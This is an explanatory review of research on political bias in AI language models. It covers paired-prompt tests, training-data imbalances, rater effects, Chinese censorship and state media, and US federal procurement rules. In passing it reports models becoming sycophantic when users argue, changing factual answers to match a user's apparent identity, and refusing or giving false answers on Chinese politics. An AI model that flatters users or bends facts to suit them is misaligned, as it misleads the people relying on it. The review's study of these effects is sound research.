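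The best remedy is for outsiders to run the tests with other graders. They can do this with Anthropic's test because the company has published the prompts and grading instructions. The Stochastic Parrot wrote 36 new pairs of prompts and had a model from another company grade the responses. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the 36. This fits Anthropic's claim but is a weak test of it, since a model that fails one pair in ten would still have a small chance of passing all 36. The drawback of publishing the test is that any developer can now train a model on it.

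### What the tests leave out

OpenAI excluded web search because it involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources. That is a reasonable way to isolate the model, but it means the scores don't cover answers based on one-sided web pages. People often use chatbots to look up information. Anthropic reported that most election conversations with Claude during the 2026 midterms were about matters such as how to register or where a candidate stood. When the subject was a judicial race or ballot measure, users were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. A voter who knows nothing about a local judge will struggle to notice a slanted answer, and a pair of essays on national healthcare policy reveals little about how the model would answer a question about that judge.

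Anthropic's test also covers only the first answer in a conversation, and results from other areas suggest that this matters. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single messages suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm, but Anthropic judged its behaviour appropriate in only 60% of longer conversations on the subject. Those conversations were probably harder in other ways too, and politics may be different. But a model that is even-handed at first could easily become less so as a user argues with it, since Llama 4 Maverick became much more sycophantic when users argued a position.

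Both companies concentrated on the United States. Anthropic acknowledges this and the single-answer format as limitations, and adds that other measures of bias might give quite different results. Phan and colleagues, who also compared matching requests, did get different results. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only 40.5% for balance of tone, although an earlier Gemini model, 2.5 Pro, had the highest score in Anthropic's test. Such scores depend on how much difference between two answers the grader tolerates, so they aren't comparable across tests.

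### Arguing both sides and still leaning

Even a perfect paired test would not detect a model's political lean. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were almost equally good at serving both sides, but they were about six points apart on the economic axis of the Political Compass, where they had to choose a side.

A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still favor one side on a questionnaire. A request for an essay against gun control specifies the conclusion, so the model only has to be able and willing to argue for it. A questionnaire leaves the conclusion open, so even a slight preference can decide the answer. If a model assigns the left-wing option a slightly higher probability than the right-wing one on every question, and always gives the more probable answer, it will choose the left-wing option every time.

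Anthropic's test includes questions about what the model would support, but a model can treat both sides alike on these by declining to give an opinion each time. Character training encourages this, and may stop a political lean from showing in most conversations without removing it.

The lean can then return whenever the user leaves a choice to the model. Someone who asks for a one-sentence summary of the immigration debate has not said which argument to put first, or which to drop if there is room for only one. In the Washington Post's 30-word test, GPT-5.5 usually dropped the right-leaning argument.

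## Where the lean comes from

The left lean of most models probably begins in the text they learn from, and post-training then changes how and when it shows. Companies and governments have also changed models' politics on purpose. Experiments show that each of these causes can change a model's answers. It is harder to say how much each contributed to a particular commercial model's lean, because most companies don't publish their training data or the guidelines they give to the people who rate answers.

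### Pretraining text

If most passages about welfare in the pretraining text argue for more of it, the model will give a higher probability to continuations that favour welfare, even without instructions to favour one side.

Feng, Park and colleagues tested this on two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued each model's pretraining separately on six collections of news articles and Reddit posts from the left, the centre and the right. All versions of a model started from the same weights, so any difference between them must come from the added text.

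Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models' scores on the Political Compass Test to the left, and training on right-leaning text moved them to the right. Left-leaning Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small, and longer training on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

The added text also affected judgments of fact when Feng and colleagues trained the versions of RoBERTa to detect false political statements. Versions with left-leaning text were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets and missed more of it from left-leaning ones, while versions with right-leaning text did the reverse. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint that the original model and both right-leaning versions rejected. The problem hardly showed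 in overall accuracy, which was 88.8% for the original model and 86.0% for the worst version.

Feng and colleagues chose partisan text, so their experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training data is one-sided enough to matter. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in the main pretraining data, by 1.8 to 1 for Olmo 3, 2.3 to 1 for Falcon 2 and 2.6 to 1 for Pythia. Olmo 3's post-training data contained less political text, but that text was more one-sided.

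| Olmo 3 training data | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Later pretraining on filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Example answers (supervised fine-tuning) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Pairs of answers (preference tuning) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The real imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones when Ceron and colleagues checked it against human labels. Even an imbalance of 1.8 to 1 could produce a consistent lean, because a model with a slight preference can pick the same side in every forced choice.

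Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The correlation averaged 0.88. For Olmo 3, it was already above 0.9 before any post-training, and the model's stances leaned the same way at every later stage. This is the best evidence that the lean starts in pretraining, but it comes from one model, the only one of the three with data for every stage.

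The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The pretraining datasets' stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's answers would probably match Olmo's data almost as well as its own. All the datasets lean left, so there is no model trained on right-leaning data for comparison. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the lean, so a model could lean much less than its data and still have a correlation of 0.9.

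### Before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training should show what post-training adds, but a base model, which has only been pretrained, tends to continue a question instead of answering it. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) got no usable yes-or-no answers from the Llama and OLMo base models by asking directly, but could make the comparison after adding example answers to the prompt. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on the bias for most questions and reversed it on several, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

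Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 12 political scales. The post-trained version was 11% more liberal on average. It scored further left than the base model on seven scales, further right on four, and the same on one. Most of the average shift comes from a scale on sexism, where the base model strongly agreed with every statement, including one that women seek power by controlling men. That could reflect a tendency to agree with statements in general rather than a bias about women. Without this scale, the average shift falls to about 3%.

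Neuman and colleagues also asked seven commercial models to estimate how far fine-tuning had moved them, and their average estimate was again 11%. The match is probably a coincidence, because models have no record of their own training on which to base an estimate.

Tam (2026) studied the same pair of Llama models in *The Neutral Mask* and found a shift towards balance. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but it called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". It seemed to take on whichever voice the opening suggested. The post-trained version described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access.

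Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Scores on this measure ranged over 1.75 points in the base model and only 0.40 in the post-trained one. The base model's scores are hard to interpret politically, since Tam derived the measure from the post-trained model. But the post-trained model still represents the difference between the parties, even though that difference doesn't normally appear in its text. That would help explain why a single sentence about the user's politics can bring back partisan answers.

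Tam suggests that the left lean may come from quizzes that forbid a balanced answer. This fits the finding in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) that the share of neutral answers rose after post-training, from 3% to 22% for Gemma 3 12B and from 5% to 16% for Qwen2.5 14B. But the quiz format does not explain the whole lean, since American readers also found a left slant in answers that models wrote freely.

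*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) found that chat versions leaned further left than base models on all four of its measures: quizzes, policy recommendations, sentiment towards 290 public figures, and use of phrases typical of each party in Congress. The task explains part of the disagreement with Tam's study, because policy recommendations require a position, while Tam's unfinished sentences let the model describe a debate.

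The incoherence of base models may explain another part of the gap between base and chat models. If a third of a base model's answers are effectively random, its measured lean will shrink by a third even if its other answers lean as far as the chat version's. Rozado raises this possibility himself. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used a role-play test and found practically no difference between a Qwen base model (25.7) and its post-trained version (26.1) on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal).

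Post-training clearly makes models hedge more. Whether it also moves them left when they take a position seems to depend on the model and the issue. I would not put much weight on any single percentage.

### How raters could move a model by accident

Preference tuning could shift a model's politics without anyone wanting it to. Suppose raters compare two answers about rent control that are equally clear and accurate, and one is slightly kinder to tenants. They pick that one 55% of the time. The training method treats this as a small difference in reward, equal to the logarithm of the odds:

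ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Training then raises the odds of the preferred answer by a factor of exp(0.20/β), where β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. At a common setting of 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to give each answer half the time would end up giving the pro-tenant one 88% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this theoretical end point, but the example shows how a preference that raters barely notice can lead the model to favour one answer most of the time.

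The raters don't have to be left-wing for this to happen. Neuman and colleagues argue that rating guidelines reward answers that avoid harm and judgmental language, and that such answers tend to sound liberal. They did not test this argument by changing the raters or the guidelines. The earlier experiment, in which Mistral-7B learned to answer Democrats and Republicans differently, is better evidence that feedback can shape a model's politics, but it doesn't show whose preferences shaped the commercial models.

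The 4.5-to-1 imbalance in Olmo 3's preference data does not settle where the lean comes from either. In preference tuning, a model learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. If both lean left equally, the pair will teach the model little about politics. A more useful count would compare the political lean of the preferred answers with that of the rejected ones.

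### Retraining and instructions

A developer who wants a particular lean can get it fairly easily. Rozado tested two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which had further training on politically skewed text. Both leaned the intended way on every measure and were more extreme overall than any other model he tested. However, RightwingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases such as "gun violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget".

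*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a few slanted example answers shifted a model's positions, even on topics the examples did not cover. These experiments show that a left lean is not built into the technology, but they don't show that any company produced its model's lean this way.

Changing a model's instructions is an even easier way to shift its lean. The New York Times tested Grok on the same questions under successive system prompts, which provides unusually direct evidence of what the instructions do. Most answers moved right but some moved left, so xAI probably did not intend all of the effects.

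A later Grok prompt, which Khetan and Khetan quote, lets the model ignore a format imposed by a political question and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. An instruction like this could also distort the results of a political quiz, which depend on the model accepting the quiz's format.

Grok's instructions may not fully explain its politics. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 political role-play scenarios and had versions of Grok, GPT and Claude score the values the models expressed, with positive scores being liberal. Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −7.8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the graders gave a deliberately balanced answer 15.5, so zero on this scale is somewhat conservative. Relative to the balanced answer, Grok was about 23 points to the right and Claude only 9 to the left.

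The researchers accessed the models through OpenRouter, a developer service where the instructions from xAI's own app would not normally apply. Some of Grok's difference from other models is therefore probably in its weights, but explaining how it arose would require xAI's training data and rating guidelines.

### Censorship in Chinese models

China is the clearest case of deliberate political bias, because the law requires it. Rules from 2023 oblige generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, 611 services had registered with the regulator by November 2025.

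Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the early 2025 version of DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and GPT-4o refused none. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

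Decades of censorship have also removed information from the Chinese internet, so the cause might be the training data rather than the companies. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. If Chinese text were the main cause, the language of the question should matter more than where the model was built. Language mattered, but much less than the developer's country. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general technical weakness as the cause.

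Pan and Xu caution that this does not prove the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the rules took effect, refused only 10% of the questions, but its academic origins could also explain the low rate. I find the refusals more informative than the errors, because a model with a gap in its training data would be likely to guess, whereas models typically learn in post-training to apologize for being unable to answer.

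The restrictions persist in newer models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests, but with only 18% of those involving one of 50 factual claims critical of China. One such claim was that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. For the larger V4 Pro, the gap between the two kinds of request was 55 percentage points.

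Some of this censorship may come from filters around a model rather than from its weights. When *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 sensitive questions about China to DeepSeek-R1, the answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models. The same model hosted on Amazon's cloud did not show this difference. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that R1's censorship carries over to smaller models trained to imitate it, which is hard to explain with a filter alone. The two explanations could both be partly right, so a business that runs a Chinese model on its own servers may avoid the filters but still inherit any censorship in the weights.

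### State media and the language of the question

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, because its media become part of their training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would remove little of the material.

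To find out whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older model with little Chinese in its original data. They trained one version on news articles that the government had scripted, another on other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the first version answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time.

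The other two versions also became more favourable, but less so. This comparison separates the effect of government scripting from the effect of training on more Chinese text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text answered that it was, but the version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

The 80% figure probably overstates the effect in commercial training, where the same articles would be mixed with far more text instead of added in one block at the end. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how closely their experiment resembles a company's training process. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models.

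If state media influence those models, answers in Chinese should favour the Chinese government more than answers in English do. In a test of GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but the team replicated the language comparison with the newest models at the time of publication.

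Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable GPT and Claude models were towards its government in the country's own language compared with English. The result held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison.

A correlation across countries can have other causes. Citizens may write more warmly about their own government than foreigners do, and critics in exile may publish in English. The experiment with scripted news makes state media a plausible cause, but it can't measure how much of the difference between languages is due to state media. State media would not explain why language also matters in disputes between countries with a free press.

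### Accident or design

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), by Buyl and colleagues, compared what models wrote in several languages about well-known political figures from several countries, according to Neuman and colleagues' summary. The title suggests that the lean is deliberate, but developers in different countries also differ in their training data, raters and laws. A match between a model's answers and its developer's country is therefore poor evidence that the developer's own ideology is the cause.

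Most of the evidence suggests that the left lean on American issues is accidental. Arya leaned left in the Washington Post's test even though Gab advertises it as conservative. DeepSeek's models support left-wing positions on American taxes and healthcare, though no Chinese regulator is known to require this. Readers still rated Grok's answers as left-leaning after xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025. Companies with such different aims are unlikely to have chosen the same lean independently. A simpler explanation is that their models learned it from shared web text, and perhaps also from being trained on the answers of older models.

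A company can be responsible for a lean that it produced by accident. Researchers have reported the lean since at least 2023, and retraining can reduce it, so a company that leaves it in place is to some extent choosing to keep it. Chinese models' refusals are largely deliberate, and Grok's shifts in July 2025 came from deliberate changes that had side effects. The favourable answers that Western models give about authoritarian governments in some languages are only partly deliberate, because the governments planned the propaganda but the AI companies probably did not plan to train their models on it.

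An experiment could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training on the American lean. Researchers would train copies of one open model, such as Olmo 3, from scratch. Half of the copies would get the usual pretraining data, and the other half would get a version with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents. Within each half, some copies would learn from the usual preference data and others from the preferences of a politically balanced group of raters. The researchers would then give every copy the same quizzes and writing tasks.

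If the lean disappeared whenever the pretraining data was balanced, the main cause would be the web text. If it disappeared only with balanced raters, the main cause would be preference tuning. A lean that survived in every copy would point to something else, such as the rules for safe answers or training for truthfulness, which the next section considers. A cheaper experiment would start from a single base model and change only the raters, which would measure their effect but not the effect of the pretraining text.

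Neither version could establish intent. A company might hire mostly left-leaning raters because it prefers their politics or because they are the people who apply, and the resulting model would be the same either way. Establishing intent would take internal documents, especially the company's guidelines for raters and the results of any political tests it ran before release.

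## Whether an answer can be both truthful and neutral

A factual answer can be both truthful and neutral if "neutral" means holding both sides' claims to the same standard of evidence. Facts alone can't settle a question about values, such as whether the state should execute murderers. Tests find that most models lean left. Because these tests mainly ask about policies and values, accuracy probably explains some of that lean but not most of it.

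### The argument that the lean is only accuracy

The argument has three steps:

1. Developers train models to be accurate.
2. On some disputed facts, the evidence favours one party's claims.
3. An accurate model will therefore agree with that party on those facts, and will look biased to anyone who expects it to split the difference.

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against honesty. A model that gave fringe claims equal weight might look more neutral, but it would be less truthful.

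Models can keep to the evidence when users doubt it. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three models retreated into false balance when users voiced scepticism about science, and one, a Llama model, asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often when they did. But developers also train models for goals other than accuracy, and factual answers can vary for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) put politically charged factual questions to Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Both gave liberal answers more often when the user seemed Hispanic, female or non-binary than when the user seemed white or male. They gave conservative answers more often to users who seemed Black than to those who seemed white. The evidence is the same for every user, so accuracy can't explain these differences.

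*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found a similar pattern using questions about German parties, including questions that contained false claims. A GPT model rejected misinformation associated with the far-right AfD more firmly than misinformation about other parties, even when it knew little about the subject. Knowledge doesn't seem to explain the corrections, since they should then have been weaker where the model knew less. Simple partisanship doesn't explain all the results either, since the model showed no false beliefs about the AfD or the conservative CDU/CSU but some about left-leaning parties.

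Step 2 has good support in the United States. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses data from Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. A note counts as helpful only if raters who usually disagree with one another approve of it, so like-minded raters can't easily get a note approved on their own. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received a helpful note. The Republican share of these posts was highest on health (82%) and lowest on the economy (64%). A random sample of posts did not contain more posts by Republicans than by Democrats.

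The 2.3 ratio is the product of two gaps of about the same size. Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and raters approved 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats'. The gap in proposals could partly reflect which posts the volunteers chose to check. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) calls it an open question whether such asymmetries come from selection or from the misinformation itself, and reports that people who request notes disproportionately target Democrats' posts. The gap in approvals is harder to dismiss, because volunteers who wrote notes only out of hostility to Republicans would probably have written weaker ones, and raters would have approved a smaller share of them.

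Other evidence supports this. According to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, the share of Republican politicians' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites a finding that over 90% of articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 election favoured Trump. The accuracy argument doesn't depend on whether conservatives are also more inclined to believe false news, which is disputed.

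This evidence is mostly about the United States. The study of politicians' links found a difference between the United States and the other countries it covered, yet models also lean left on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions. Counting misleading posts also doesn't show which party is right about the facts that a political quiz touches on, since a thousand accounts repeating a single rumour can produce a thousand misleading posts.

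### From some facts to a general lean

The argument is weakest where it moves from step 3 to the lean that researchers have measured. Step 3 concerns disputed facts, while most of the tests use questions about what a government should do. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall can make this point in defense of their user-rating study, in which most of the questions involved trade-offs between values. For example, the readers who saw a left slant in an answer recommending that America abolish the death penalty were objecting to a recommendation rather than a factual claim.

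Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same distinction when they chose the 20 issues for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. For example, they asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. The default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick still received more approval on average from the liberal side than from the conservative side. Grok 4.1 was the exception, because the direction of its lean varied by issue.

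Some models are also further left than the Democrats they supposedly resemble, which siding with Democrats on the facts would not by itself explain. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 46 policy questions from a survey of American voters and found that GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo and two other models took positions considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. Röttger and colleagues found that models were more extreme than the voters of either party on 10 issues, mostly in a progressive direction.

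A defender of the accuracy argument could answer that policy questions contain factual ones, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. Someone who concludes that it doesn't has one less reason to support it. Accuracy could shift policy answers in this way, though no study has measured by how much. Researchers could test the argument by comparing a model's answers on disputed facts where the evidence favours the left with those where it favours the right. A model that was accurate and had no political bias would look conservative on the second group.

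Hagendorff's argument relies on moral judgements as well as accuracy. Companies train models to avoid harm and treat people fairly, but not to honour loyalty, authority or the sacred, which conservatives tend to value more than liberals do. That is a plausible cause of a left lean. But choosing which values to train for is a moral decision, and evidence can't show that a model should give no weight to loyalty. Hagendorff also cites studies that associate left-leaning governments with lower inequality, less military spending and better public health. It is hard to infer causes from such correlations, and counting lower military spending as a good outcome assumes a view that many conservatives reject.

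### Reward models trained for truth

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) seems at first to support Hagendorff, who cites it. It reports an experiment with reward models, which score text so that a language model in training can learn to write what scores well. The researchers trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements higher than false ones, using four datasets that covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. Very little of this material was political, and the researchers removed the political statements they found.

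The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement, which GPT-3.5 had written to match in topic, style and length. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap between left and right was usually bigger in larger models.

The table shows the gap for each topic, which is the topic's coefficient in the study's regression plus the main effect of −0.050. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

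| Topic | Gap | Topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 | Minimum wage | −0.014 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 | Animal rights | −0.013 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 | Higher education | +0.013 |
| Immigration | −0.101 | Healthcare | +0.017 |
| Income inequality | −0.072 | Education | +0.023 |
| Climate change | −0.066 | Taxation | +0.031 |
| Gun control | −0.045 | Death penalty | +0.151 |
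| Infrastructure | −0.037 | | |

Gaps of one or two hundredths are too small to interpret. The larger ones don't follow the pattern we would expect if the accuracy argument were right. Climate change, where science most clearly supports one side, should show one of the biggest gaps, but its gap is less than a third of the one for labour unions. On the death penalty the models preferred the conservative statements, although a set of science questions can't establish whether execution is right or wrong.

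Training for truth evidently changed the scores for value statements too, but Fulay and colleagues could not find out why. They tested whether the cause was superficial word patterns, such as negations being more common in both the false and the right-leaning statements, and this seemed likely for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets. Another possibility is that the models had learned in pretraining to associate factual writing with left-leaning text, and that the new training strengthened the association.

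Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favoured the left, but the order of topics by size of gap was different. Climate change had the largest gap and animal rights had one almost as large, while on taxation the models scored conservative statements slightly higher.

These models are all old now, and nobody appears to have repeated the truth-training experiment on newer ones. Later work supports only the finding about size. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voter questionnaire, and found that the larger models preferred left-leaning parties most strongly. That could mean models move left as they become more accurate, or only that small models answer more randomly.

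### Five standards of neutrality

People may use different standards when they call an answer neutral. The table shows how five of these standards apply to a question of fact and a question of values on the same subject.

| Standard | Is human activity warming the climate? | Should the government tax carbon emissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | The user doesn't learn a well-established fact | The model takes no side, but gives no help |
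| Equal space | Half the answer defends a false claim | Both sides get their case at the same length |
| Space in proportion to evidence | Yes, with the reasons and the remaining uncertainties | Evidence covers the tax's effects, but not how much each effect matters |
| Space in proportion to public opinion | Denial gets more space where more people believe it | The more popular view gets more space, and the balance varies by country |
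| User choice | A user who wants to hear "no" can get it | The user gets the case for whichever side they request |

Refusing to answer a political question has political effects of its own. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusals could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. A partial answer can have political effects too. A model asked how much of a budget should go to schools might say only that schools now get 30%, which some users would take as approval of that figure.

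Giving both sides equal space works for the tax question but not for the warming one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of one-sided writing in the news, attributes false balance to journalists' honest wish to let readers judge for themselves. It also cites research in which a false claim influenced readers even though a fact-check accompanied it.

Giving space in proportion to the evidence is the only one of the five approaches that reliably gets the warming question right. It can also answer part of the tax question, since economists can estimate how far a tax would cut emissions and what it would cost households. But no estimate can settle how much a poor family's heating bill should count against the welfare of people born in 2080.

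Public opinion at least gives a measurable answer to whose values should count, but a small minority would almost disappear from that answer, however good its arguments. Letting users choose the viewpoint avoids imposing anyone's values and works well for a persuasive essay, but it amounts to sycophancy when applied to facts.

A sensible rule would be to use evidence for the factual parts of a question and give equal space to different views on the parts that depend on values. Much of the disagreement would then be about which questions have a settled answer. Fisher and colleagues treated some questions about values as settled when they tested four models on statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights. They thought a model should simply answer these, without listing viewpoints. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly presented several viewpoints. Both models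 are now outdated, but developers still have to decide which moral claims a model should treat as settled.

### Letting opponents judge the answer

Stray and colleagues propose letting people who disagree with each other judge value questions. They define a neutral answer as the one with the highest approval both sides can share, which they call maximum equal approval. For an answer y to a prompt x, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval scores. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|.

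Take three invented answers about a carbon tax:

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 45% | 35 |
| B | 66% | 63% | 3 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Answer C has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer B to it, so C is not on the frontier. B is the neutral choice because its gap is much smaller than A's. The frontier requirement keeps an answer that everyone dislikes equally, such as a vague refusal, from counting as neutral.

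To test the idea, Stray and colleagues collected 200 prompts from Reddit posts on the 20 issues and had 7,434 Americans rate the models' answers. Each participant rated one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it. "Balanced" answers, which gave one short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement, were neutral most often. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than five percentage points. People's approval of them was on average less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that argued for their own side. Answers to charged prompts got lower approval than answers to neutral prompts on the same issues.

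A company that worries about losing users can take some encouragement from this result, but it applies to short answers that GPT 5.4 was told to write in a fixed format. It doesn't show that people would accept balance in every conversation. The method also can't handle factual questions. If one side believes something false, a true answer will lose that side's approval, and a model trying to equalise approval would have to soften the truth. Stray and colleagues avoid this by restricting the definition to disputes over values.

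### Impossible but worth approximating

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible in principle, because being neutral already favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. Neutrality is also hard to verify, since nobody can trace all the consequences of an answer and a developer's intentions are hard to establish. Political bias in the training text and among raters makes neutrality technically difficult as well.

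Someone who accepts all of this could still call a model neutral in a narrower sense. Fisher and colleagues mention one, in which a principle is neutral if its justification doesn't assume that one way of living is better than another. Their argument mainly rules out an answer that would be neutral by everyone's standard. It doesn't rule out judging one answer more neutral than another, and the philosopher Joseph Raz, whom they quote, held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

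Fisher and colleagues suggest eight ways to get closer to neutrality, each with a drawback. Some apply to a single answer. For example, a model could present all reasonable viewpoints, but this can make answers long and requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Others apply to a whole system. A model could treat every user the same, which ignores what they want, or reflect each user's own politics, which risks reinforcing them. Another option is a market of models with different, openly stated political leans. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" to tell users about those leans, with separate labels for different countries. A label would not remove the bias, and they note evidence that models can influence people who know about it.

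### What the US government demands from suppliers

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025) allows US agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

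The order's truth-seeking principle resembles the evidence standard, and its exception for prompted judgments resembles user choice. Its use of DEI as the example of dogma doesn't fit any of the five standards, because the order includes no example from the other side.

The government argues that ideology can make a model less accurate. The order describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a chatbot that said nobody should misgender a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate private models but shouldn't buy ones that sacrifice truth to an agenda. The Department of Energy (2026) adds in its guidance that neutral tools protect public trust in the institutions that use them. Both concerns are reasonable for a buyer, because an agency that answers citizens' questions with a chatbot is in a sense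 speaking to them itself.

OMB's memorandum M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, is milder than the order. It restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI and sets no required bias score. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of tests with paired political prompts, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply its terms to those systems where practicable. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

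The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, then wrote a standard clause. The June 2026 draft, quoted by the law firm Venable (2026), required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and barred contractors from intentionally introducing partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. GSA removed most of this from the final version, which took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty.

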